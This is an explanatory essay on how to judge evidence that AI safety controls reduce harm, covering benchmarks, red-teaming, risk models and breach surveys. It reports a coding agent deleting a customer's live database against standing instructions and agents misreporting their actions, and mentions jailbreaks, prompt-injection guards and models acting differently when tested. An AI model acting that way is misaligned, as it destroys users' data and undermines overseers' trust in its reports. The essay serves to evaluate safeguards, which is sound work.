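# What counts as credible evidence that an AI safety control reduces harm

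## What a safety control is, and what it means to say that it reduces harm

A safety control is a measure added to an AI system, or to the way people use it, to prevent or limit harm. Common kinds are content filters, access limits, human review, monitoring and age limits. Companies, insurers and governments say that particular controls reduce harm, and some controls are becoming legally required. Saying that a control reduces harm is a factual claim that less harm happens with it than would have happened without it.

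There is little direct evidence for that claim. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists the shortage of evidence on how well safeguards work in real use among the main problems for policymakers. It also says it is too early to tell in detail how the first laws on AI risk management, such as California's SB 53, will affect actual risk. Controls in cybersecurity, driving and online platforms have been tested for longer, so they offer comparisons where there is no evidence from AI yet.

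### Controls and safeguards

The word "control" comes from risk management. ISO 31000, the international guideline in that field, defines it as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Control* gives this definition and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". So a measure can count as a control without working. The US standards institute NIST is now adapting its large catalogue of security controls for computer systems to AI, in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". AI researchers more often say "safeguard", which means the same thing as "control".

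The word "control" has two other uses. "AI control" is the name of a research programme on containing models that their operators do not trust, and the "control" in an experiment is the comparison condition, which does not include the treatment.

AI companies introduced several kinds of safety control in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with a content filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the system hands certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model instead of answering them. Anthropic also used an access limit, offering a sister model with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In August, OpenAI introduced an age-based control. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users who give their age as 13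 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a version with stronger protections.

Human review means a person approves an AI system's actions before the system carries them out. Bengio and colleagues call it essential in some safety-critical uses, but note that reviewers tend to defer to the system and that there is a limit to how fast people can make decisions. Monitoring means a developer watches how people use a model and closes the accounts of those who misuse it, though some misuse is hard to detect.

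### From the control to the harm

To spare someone harm, a control has to be in place and work as configured. It then has to stop a failure or misuse that would otherwise have gone ahead, and stopping it has to prevent an incident that would have hurt someone.

When OpenAI launched its age limit, for example, the control was in place, but whether it works as configured depends on the age estimate. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change over time and that adults can verify their age to remove the teen protections. An adult mistaken for a teenager therefore has a reason to complain, but a fifteen-year-old mistaken for an adult does not, so the second error is likely to go unreported. Even when the estimate is right, the control reduces harm only if the protections stop a conversation that would have caused harm and the teenager doesn't have it somewhere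 else.

Official assessments usually stop partway along this chain. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) tells assessors to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST describes the desired outcome as the system and the organisation meeting their security and privacy requirements. A firm can meet all of these without anyone knowing whether fewer people got hurt.

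A control can be present and still fail. In July 2025, a coding agent (an AI system that runs commands on a user's behalf) made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had a standing rule against changes and that the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. If a survey had asked SaaStr the week before whether it had a rule restricting its AI agents, the answer would have been yes.

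Each kind of evidence gives a view of a different part of the chain.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers can see | What stays out of sight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company surveys | Whether firms say the control is in place, and the incidents they recall | Whether the control works |
| Laboratory tests | Whether the control works as configured and stops the failures or attacks that testers stage | What real users do, and whether anyone is spared harm |
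| Incident reports | Incidents that happened and came to light | Incidents that the control prevented |
| Insurance claims | Losses that policyholders suffered and claimed for | Harm that no policy covers |
| Natural experiments and randomised deployments | Any outcome the researchers record, with and without the control | Outcomes they did not record, and other settings |

Because harm is hard to observe, people often measure a proxy outcome instead, meaning an earlier effect of the control that is easier to measure. The standard example is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Medical researchers have the same problem, and the Catalogue of Bias, an Oxford reference work on errors in health research, uses the term "substitution game bias" for replacing an important clinical outcome with a surrogate marker.

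A proxy is useful to the extent that it tracks harm, and a refusal rate can easily fail to do so. The rate rises when a filter blocks more dangerous requests, but also when it blocks more harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. If a user succeeds on the sixth attempt, the statistics include five refusals even though the user got the harmful output.

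### The effect, and why nobody can observe it directly

The effect of a control is the expected harm with the control minus the expected harm without it, in the same setting:

effect = E[harm with the control] − E[harm without the control]

"Expected" means that each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance each year of an incident that costs $1 million, and human review would lower the chance to 6 per cent. Expected annual harm would fall from $100,000 to $60,000, so the effect would be minus $40,000. A negative effect means that the control reduces harm. The effect can also be positive, for example when a filter adds harm by turning away a frightened parent's question about an overdose.

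The firm cannot both have human review and go without it in the same year. The statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), writes Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for the outcome that a unit u (a person, a firm, a room in a house) would have under a treatment t, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for its outcome under the alternative c. The effect on that unit is Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u). Since the unit gets either t or c, one of the two outcomes always stays unknown. Holland gave this problem its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A firm that brought in human review in January and had no incident by December knows only Y<sub>t</sub>(u). Review may have prevented an incident, or the firm may have been one of the 90 in 100 that would have had none anyway, and it cannot tell which from its logs.

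Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which need assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that the unit stays the same over time. If you flick a switch and the light comes on, you credit the switch because you believe the room would otherwise have stayed dark. You would be less sure if the light had been flickering on and off by itself. The other way is to estimate the average effect across many units instead of the effect on one. The average outcome among units with the treatment stands in for E(Y<sub>t</sub>), the average among units without it stands in for E(Y<sub>c</sub>), and the difference estimates the average effect. This works only if the two groups would have had the same average outcome under the same conditions, so the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on how each unit came to be in its group.

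Software is more like the light switch than most things are, because an experimenter can copy it and run it again. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit accident offline in two versions. In the first, the agent's software tests use the live database, the cause given in the original report. In the second, they use a temporary database. Nothing else differs. Agents built on current models wiped the live data in about half of sessions with the first version and in none of 15 sessions with the second. If the temporary database is the safety control, the difference between the two rates estimates its effect.

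Even so, by the same paper's calculation, zero harmful sessions out of 15 is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20 per cent. The rebuild also differs from the original event, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs, filled in missing details with neutral defaults, and ran models from 2026. They can say what a separate database does for their agents in their copy. We can only infer that one would have saved SaaStr's data, though I would guess the inference is a good one.

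### Relative and absolute reductions

Suppose firms without a control have 10 incidents per 100 firms in a year, and the control reduces this to 6. The relative reduction is 40 per cent, and the absolute reduction is 4 incidents per 100 firms. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, a paper on the use of effect estimates in public health, accepts either a ratio or a difference as a measure of effect. Someone selling the control will probably quote the relative reduction because it makes the effect look larger.

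Relative and absolute reductions lead to different decisions when incidents are rare. If a control cuts the rate from 10 per 100 firms to 6 per 100, the relative reduction is 40 per cent, and 25 firms have to adopt the control for one of them to avoid an incident. If the rate falls from 10 per 10,000 firms to 6 per 10,000, the relative reduction is still 40 per cent, but 2,500 firms have to adopt it. Readers therefore need the starting rate as well as the percentage to judge how much harm the control prevents and whether it is worth its price.

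### Displacement

A control can also move harm to another product. This displacement is a serious problem for any study that looks at one company at a time.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, describes how offenders can avoid a provider's controls by using other models. Providers of closed models, which run only on the provider's own computers, can check requests and outputs with classifiers. But offenders also use open models, which anyone can download, and train them further on abuse material. They do this on their own machines, where no provider sees their requests and content moderation is not feasible. A closed provider that tightens its filter may therefore see a real fall in abusive images on its own service while some of the people responsible continue elsewhere.

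Suppose the filter stops 100 images a month, but the same people make 70 of them with an open model instead. The provider's service then produces 100 fewer images, while the total falls by only 30. The provider's own data contain only the first figure, which overstates the total reduction by 70 images. Displacement depends on how good the alternatives are and how easy they are to reach, so it should be smaller for a filter on a model with no close rival than for a filter on one of many similar image generators.

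### Four ways a comparison can mislead

The HTA Glossary, a dictionary for people who assess medical technologies, defines bias as a systematic error that may distort a study's results because of weaknesses in its design, analysis or reporting. A bigger sample does not remove it. Four sources of bias recur in studies of safety controls.

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both who adopts a control and how much harm they suffer. The factor most often suspected is organisational maturity, meaning how well a firm manages risk in general. A careful firm is more likely to buy monitoring, and would have had fewer incidents even without it.

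A selection effect arises when the cases researchers study, or the firms that adopt a control, are not typical. For instance, Wang and colleagues could rebuild only reported incidents, and they preferred those with the most detailed sources.

Detection bias arises when some organisations notice more of their incidents than others. A firm that installs monitoring may record more incidents in the first year simply because it has started to look for them.

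Reporting bias arises when people disclose some incidents or results and withhold others. A vendor that tries its filter with five customers and publishes only the best result is not lying, but readers will expect too much of the filter.

These errors can bias results in opposite directions. Confounding by organisational maturity makes a control look better than it is, while detection bias can make monitoring look harmful, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. Counts of reports are especially hard to interpret. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports of AI-related child exploitation material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. More material, more searching by companies and more willingness to report would each raise that count. Judged by the raw count alone, a filter introduced in January 2025 would therefore appear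 to have failed badly, whatever its actual effect.

### Four questions for any study

A claim that a control reduces harm has meaning only relative to a stated alternative. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Wang and colleagues chose their comparison well when they tested their own safeguard, a warning after each tool output that names the hazard and its consequence. With the warning, harm fell to 2 per cent for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but any interruption might have made the agent more careful. So they also tried a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard. Harm stayed between 83 and 98 per cent with that note, which suggests that the warning worked because of its content.

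How far we can trust a comparison between firms with and without a control depends on how the control was assigned. If firms chose for themselves, confounding is the first explanation to rule out for any difference in harm. The comparison is more trustworthy if lawmakers or a supplier decided for reasons unrelated to the firms' risk. If the control was assigned at random, the groups differ only by chance.

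The strength of the evidence depends partly on which outcome the researchers measured, how far along the chain from control to harm it lies, and who or what measured it. Wang and colleagues had a program inspect the files and databases after each session, because agents misreport their own actions, as Replit's agent did.

People who test a safety control may gain from a favorable result. A vendor wants to sell its filter, and a developer wants to release its model. Academics have interests too. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested a warning that they had proposed. Such an interest is a good reason to ask for the data and any unpublished results, though it does not make a result false. Outsiders often cannot get this information for AI safeguards because, as Kale and colleagues point out, developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of how their safety mechanisms work.

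## Laboratory tests: benchmark scores, red-teaming and risk models

Much of the published evidence that AI safety controls work comes from tests that developers run on their safeguards before release. The big advantage of these tests is that testers can run the same attack with the safeguard on and off, as in the Replit rebuild. But the tests record only what the model wrote or did, not whether the safeguard prevented harm to anyone, so every score is a proxy outcome.

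### Refusals, attacks and effort

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed list of harmful requests. Testers send each request to the model and count the refusals. A model that refused everything would earn a perfect score, so testers also need a list of harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared four very different models on requests written in code. Their scores differed by at most 0.08 on the harmful requests, but by two-thirds of the range on the harmless ones. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) also found that, of 44 models, the one with the least harmful output refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

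Red-teaming tests safeguards against people or other AI models that keep trying to get harmful output past them, whereas a plain benchmark tests only single requests. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. This rate depends on the definition of success, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes several rules. One counts any reply that contains none of 37 refusal phrases as a success, even if the reply is gibberish. Another has a model rate the harm from 1 to 5 and counts anything from 3 up. A third uses a classifier that reads only the first 1,500 characters, so it would miss harm further down. Two teams using different rules could report quite different rates for the same replies.

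The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran the same 1,024 tasks with and without a guard that scans web pages for hidden instructions before an AI agent reads them.

| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack succeeds on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
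| Agent completes its task when nobody attacks | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The guard cuts the attack success rate by two-thirds on the first attempt, but by only a tenth against an attacker with 64 attempts. Both figures are correct, and I expect the seller to quote the first and a critic the second. The bottom row shows the burden the guard places on ordinary users.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) give another reason why a single refusal is weak evidence. A language model generates its words partly by chance, so it can refuse in one sample and still have a substantial probability of giving a harmful answer in the next. If that probability is 2 per cent, most tests will show a refusal, but someone who asks 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

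Some testers measure how long a skilled person needs to defeat a model's safeguards, rather than how often attacks succeed. One is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past every system they tried. Time is probably a better proxy than a success rate, since safeguards of this kind work largely by slowing people down, but whether a delay of several hours deters attackers depends on who they are.

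### Seven safeguards under the same attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran one of the more careful comparisons in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They attacked Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, first without a safeguard in place and then with each of seven safeguards in turn. They made 300 attempts per condition, with 100 harmful requests in each of three separate runs. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced.

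| Safeguard | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 |
| Standing instruction that prompts the model to refuse | 0.75 |
| Detector reading the model's internal activity, early layer | 0.75 |
| Check for odd-looking text | 0.74 |
| Detector reading the model's internal activity, middle layer | 0.73 |
| Filter for improbable wording | 0.72 |
| Vote over several slightly altered copies of the request | 0.65 |
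| Guard model, a separate model that classifies requests and replies | 0.03 |

The 95 per cent interval around the undefended success rate runs from 0.69 to 0.79. The rates for five of the six safeguards other than the guard model fall inside that interval, so the experiment provides no evidence that they helped. The sixth, the vote, helped a little: when the researchers matched attempts one to one, 43 succeeded only without it and 15 only with it. The guard model stopped nearly all attempts.

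Some of the safeguards that failed against this attacker look good on an easier test. The middle-layer detector blocked 89 per cent of the harmful requests when they were undisguised, but none of the attacker's disguised versions. A developer could truthfully publish only the 89 per cent figure, and readers would not learn that the safeguard gave no protection against this attacker. Even the guard model's result depends partly on which attack was used. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it 19 per cent of the time.

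Alotaibi and Ahmed used an AI model to judge whether each reply was harmful, but the grader refused to answer on 240 of 8,003 replies. A scoring script that looks for the verdict "harmful" would count these as failed attacks, yet a second grader, from a different developer, judged all 240 and found 167 harmful. Counting the refusals as failures would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for every condition except the guard model, which blocked almost everything before it reached the grader. The undefended rate, for instance, would have been 0.66 instead of 0.74.

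An error of that size hardly matters next to the gap between 0.74 and 0.03, but it is as large as the whole benefit of the vote. A vendor could report an eight-point improvement from a filter that does nothing if it scored its own filter one way and took the undefended figure from a paper that scored the other way.

One of the two researchers also labelled 618 replies by hand without seeing the automatic graders' verdicts, and judged 494 of them harmful, compared with the graders' 402. The sample leaned towards hard cases. Using the human labels instead raised attack success by at most 6 points for any safeguard, so the ranking is fairly reliable for this model, though it may not hold for a current commercial one. Alotaibi and Ahmed picked Vicuna because its own defences are weak, so enough attacks would succeed to compare the safeguards.

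### Showing that little harmful help remains

Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that a successful attack is more informative than a failed one. One successful attack proves that harmful help remains available. To show that little of it remains, a developer needs evidence about the whole system, which few published claims include.

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (the same kind of calculation as for the 15 harmless sessions in the Replit rebuild). At that rate, a service that gets 100,000 harmful requests a month would answer 1,000 of them. The 1 per cent figure applies only if real users ask for the same things as the testers, in the same ways.

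The model that scores as safest on a benchmark may well not be the safest on kinds of harmful request the benchmark left out. Bhatti and Vaddina picked the safest of their 44 models on some categories of harmful request, then tested it on categories they had held back. It gave harmful output on 11 per cent of those requests, while in each category some other model, not always the same one, gave none. When they instead split the requests at random, so that the test included familiar categories, the gap between the chosen model and the best ones shrank to 3 points. A buyer who chooses a model by its benchmark score is in the first situation whenever users make a kind of harmful request that the benchmark didn't cover.

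A product may include filters, monitoring and account bans, so testing the model without them can make the product look more dangerous than it is. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues for red-teaming against realistic threats, with the monitoring included. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, says its members test safeguards both individually and together, because safeguards that work alone can have weaknesses in combination.

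Testing them together matters because the results of separate tests don't simply multiply. Suppose one safeguard lets through a share p<sub>1</sub> of attacks and another lets through p<sub>2</sub> of the same attacks. The share that gets past both is

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each let through 10 per cent would together let through 1 per cent if their failures had nothing to do with each other. With a correlation of 0.5 they let through 5.5 per cent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several safeguards at once, more got through than the separate results implied, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The full stack also refused harmless requests 83 per cent of the time, where the separate results implied 60.

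Even a good test of a whole system may not apply to the version people use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* checked the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough for an outsider to connect a safety evaluation to the version now in service. Developers change prompts, filters and routing after release, and a score from before those changes can't show whether they helped.

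### A proxy that improved while deaths rose

Even if testers measured attack success perfectly, on the real product and against realistic attackers, a lower success rate would not necessarily mean less harm. Medicine has a classic example of a proxy failing in this way. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so there was good reason to hope they would save lives.

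The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the proxy test. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

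Nobody had mismeasured the extra beats. They were a real risk factor, the drugs really did suppress them, and more patients died anyway.

A content filter could go wrong in a similar way, by turning away people in a crisis or driving determined users to a model that nobody monitors. An attack success rate would not capture either harm. In AI training, a penalty has similarly hidden a behaviour instead of reducing it. Many proxies in medicine do track the outcome, unlike the one in CAST, and attack success may too. But that link needs its own evidence, which nobody has collected for most AI safeguards.

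### From red-teaming results to an estimate of risk

One way to fill the gap is with a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for an invented developer. Several of its authors work at AISI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. This one concerns novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

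The developer first asks experts on the threat to write a set of harmful requests that a malicious user would need answered. A red team, offered large payments for success, then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer then plots a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

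Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer tests them separately. The developer tells red-team members when they would have been banned, but lets them keep their accounts and adds time to their score instead. It works out how much time to add by having a separate team try to get round the identity checks that stop banned users from coming back. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

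Next comes what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which turns time into harm. For any version A of the assistant, including no assistant at all, the expected harm per year is

R(A) = a × D × ∫ p<sub>A</sub>(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) is the distribution of time people are willing to put in, and p<sub>A</sub>(t) is the chance that someone who puts in time t succeeds. The integral averages that chance over this distribution. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

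In the model, safeguards only add delay. If a person could make r requests in r/Q days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another E(r) days, that person reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days. The model counts people who give up before then as deterred.

In a hypothetical example, people make 100 attempts a year, half of them giving up after 10 weeks and half after 30. With no assistant, nobody succeeds in 10 weeks and 1 per cent succeed in 30, which gives 0.5 successes a year. An assistant without safeguards raises the chances to 1 and 4 per cent, or 2.5 successes. Safeguards slow everyone down, which lowers the chances to 0 and 1.5 per cent, or 0.75 successes. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant, compared with no assistant, is 0.25 successes a year. The safeguards themselves prevent 1.75 successes a year, which is the difference between the assistant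 with and without them.

If the experts misjudged people's patience and all 100 last 30 weeks, the uplift doubles to 0.5, even though the red team's results have not changed.

In the last step, after release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses. If the forecast risk nears the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline with a simulation in which all safeguards suddenly fail. In their example, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to make use of the model's help. They acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary, and they leave open how to handle harms that someone could cause in days.

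Only a few of the inputs come directly from tests of the safeguards.

| Input | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured by a separate team, with expert adjustment for illegal methods |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and how fast people make requests | Judged by experts, who draw on tests of what the model can do |
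| Chance of success with no assistant | Judged |
| Number of attempts per year, and how long people persist | Judged |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Judged |
| Whether the test requests resemble real ones | Judged |

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents its risk model, which relies mostly on expert opinion, as the critical link between a safeguard's technical performance and overall risk. Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can set each one to err towards overstating risk. One assumption is that novices send a safeguarded assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one. The calculation leaves out anyone who gives up and switches to a rival's open model, unless the experts count that model's help in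 their estimates for novices with no assistant.

The argument also depends on the assistant behaving in the test as it will in use, which might not hold if the model suspects it is being tested. Monitoring after release can partly check this, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehavior by AI systems are weakening.

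Although the risk model relies on guesswork, it is more useful than a bare score for judging whether a safeguard would deter attackers. The time AISI's testers needed to find a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. But a few hours is a small delay in an attempt that lasts at least two weeks, so this 40-fold improvement might deter almost nobody. Novices would presumably need longer than AISI's professionals to find a jailbreak themselves, but only minutes to use one that somebody had posted online.

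### When nothing better will arrive in time

Defenders of laboratory evidence can fairly argue that there is little alternative to it for rare catastrophic misuse. Suppose that AI assistants without safeguards would lead to an average of one mass-casualty attack every 50 years, and that safeguards would halve the rate. The chance of a decade with no attack would be about 82 per cent without the safeguards and 90 per cent with them. Ten years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the safeguards worked, and a trial of any practical size would do little better. Outcome data could settle the question only after attacks had happened. Clymer and colleagues similarly say that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

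I think this is right, but only for harms too rare to count. Coding agents that delete data and chatbots that give teenagers dangerous advice cause harm often enough for someone to compare outcomes with and without a safeguard. A developer who reports only a refusal rate for those harms has chosen evidence that is easier to get.

The lack of an alternative to expert guesses does not make them more reliable. Developers benefit from low risk estimates, and they usually choose the experts. Erring towards caution helps, although Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which exaggerate risk too much amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Publishing the estimates would let outsiders substitute their own and see whether the conclusion still holds. Some of the guesses can also be checked without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, a developer's account records should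 give at least a rough idea of how long people keep trying after their first ban.

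## Surveys of companies by vendors and consultancies

Survey researchers ask companies which controls they have and what has gone wrong, so their figures concern losses in real use rather than attacks staged in a laboratory. The most quoted surveys on AI controls come from firms that sell security products or advice. In these surveys, companies with more controls usually report fewer or less expensive incidents, but that gap does not by itself show that the controls caused the difference.

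### IBM's breach study

IBM has published a report on the cost of data breaches for two decades. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, while IBM pays for the study and analyses the answers. *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the latest edition by the law and technology news site ComplexDiscovery, reports that Ponemon held 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations in 17 industries about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. All 602 organisations had suffered a breach.

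Ponemon picked the organisations by judgement, not at random, so margins of error do not apply. It did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differ from those that agreed, and it believes its list leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. The interviewees describe their own organisations' controls.

The costs are estimates too. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), interviewees placed each kind of cost on a number line instead of giving an exact figure, and the researchers extrapolated the value of lost customers. They also left out very small and very large breaches. The largest breach in the sample exposed 113,620 records, so the average cost describes only mid-sized breaches.

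### What the 92 per cent refers to

In the 2026 edition, 21 per cent of the organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of these, 92 per cent lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who can use a model, for example by tying permissions to a person's role. The 2025 figures were 13 and 97 per cent. IBM concluded in 2025 that ungoverned AI systems are "more likely to be breached".

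The 92 per cent figure is the share of victims that lacked access controls. A company deciding whether to buy these controls needs to compare how often companies with and without them become victims. If 92 per cent of all companies lacked access controls, then about 92 per cent of victims would lack them even if the controls did nothing.

The 2025 edition's figure of 97 per cent means little without knowing how common the controls are among everyone else, which that edition did not report. The 2026 edition, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), reports that only 40 per cent of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measure the same thing, they can be used to fill in a table.

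| | AI incident | No AI incident | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

Bayes' rule turns the published share into the useful one:

P(incident | no controls) = P(no controls | incident) × P(incident) / P(no controls) = 0.92 × 0.21 / 0.60 ≈ 0.32

The same calculation for organisations with controls gives about 0.04. The odds ratio, which is the odds of an incident without controls divided by the odds with them, is (116 × 231) / (10 × 245), or about 11. If access controls caused this difference, they would prevent nearly nine in ten AI incidents, which very few security measures could match.

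The whole calculation depends on about ten organisations that had controls and an AI incident anyway. In 2025 there were only about two, so the fall from 97 to 92 per cent comes from a difference of a few organisations between samples of different companies.

People who repeat percentages like these also tend to apply them to the wrong group. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that 68 per cent of organisations with an AI incident lacked AI governance policies, but that figure describes all 602 organisations. Joos's *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (2026) keeps the right group, but its headline changes "proper" controls to "basic" ones, which makes the victims sound more careless.

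### Why an odds ratio of 11 is not an effect

The two percentages appear to come from different questions. The 40 per cent is the share of organisations that use any access controls on AI. The 92 per cent is the share of victims that said they lacked *proper* access controls, and they made that judgement after an intruder had got in, which gave them good reason to think their controls were not proper.

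This hindsight could in principle produce the entire gap. Suppose 50 of the 126 victims had some access controls, the same 40 per cent share as everyone else, and 40 of those 50 decided afterwards that theirs had not been good enough. IBM would have published the same 92 and 40 per cent, even though organisations with and without controls had AI incidents at the same rate, a true odds ratio of 1. I find it hard to believe that four in five victims with controls would judge them inadequate. But if 25 victims had controls and 15 of them judged them inadequate, the odds ratio would still fall from 11 to about 3.4.

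Sampling only breached companies probably has the opposite effect, making controls look less effective than they are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 companies with AI access controls have an AI incident in a year, compared with 40 of 1,000 companies without them. The risk is four times as high without controls. Companies that are lax about AI are often lax in general, so suppose also that 50 of the companies with controls and 100 of those without suffer some other breach instead. A researcher who interviews only breached companies and compares those that had AI incidents with those that had other breaches gets an odds ratio of (40 × 50) / (10 × 100), which is 2.

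The comparison group in such a sample is more careless than companies in general, so some of the fourfold gap would come from that carelessness rather than from the missing AI controls. The bias would run the other way if companies with AI controls were more attractive targets for other attacks. Either way, a sample made up entirely of victims cannot be used to estimate how likely a company is to be breached. The 32 and 4 per cent are shares of breached organisations, not annual risks.

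Companies also differ in how much AI they have that could be attacked. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business. At companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 54 per cent of respondents said they were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller ones. If one in nine of the organisations in IBM's sample used no AI, about 67 of them had no AI system to attack and no reason to control access to one. The table would count them as organisations that had no controls and came to no harm. Removing them raises the odds ratio from 11 to about 15.

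Heavy use of AI can also hide the benefit of controls, because a company with 200 AI systems has more to lose than a company with two and more reason to install controls. Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, notes that the companies that get the most out of AI report more negative consequences from it, although they also do more to reduce the risks. Companies that rush AI into use without controls would instead exaggerate the benefit, and IBM's figures do not show which kind of company is more common.

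Some of the incidents may have had little to do with access controls on the model. IBM (2026) reports two most common causes, at 27 per cent each: compromised plug-ins, applications and connections between programs; and badly configured cloud services. If an attacker came in through a compromised plug-in, stricter permissions on the model might or might not have limited the damage. The survey records that victims lacked the control but does not show whether attackers exploited its absence.

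I would still guess that access controls reduce AI incidents, because it is easy to see how they would, but the survey adds little evidence for this.

### Cheaper breaches and less harm

IBM also compares breach costs. In the 2026 edition, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work averaged $4 million per breach, against $5.93 million for those that used none. These tools are cybersecurity controls that use AI, not controls on AI, so the result is only a comparison case here. IBM writes that companies using the tools "cut breach costs" by almost $2 million, but as ComplexDiscovery points out, the study does not adjust for the maturity of a company's security programme, so confounding could explain the difference.

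Even a real fall in the average cost per breach would not necessarily mean that harm had fallen. Suppose a group of companies suffers eight breaches costing $1 million each and two costing $10 million each. The total is $28 million and the average is $2.8 million. A control that prevents all eight small breaches lowers the total to $20 million but raises the average to $10 million. A survey of victims would not include the prevented breaches, so the control would appear to have more than tripled the cost of a breach.

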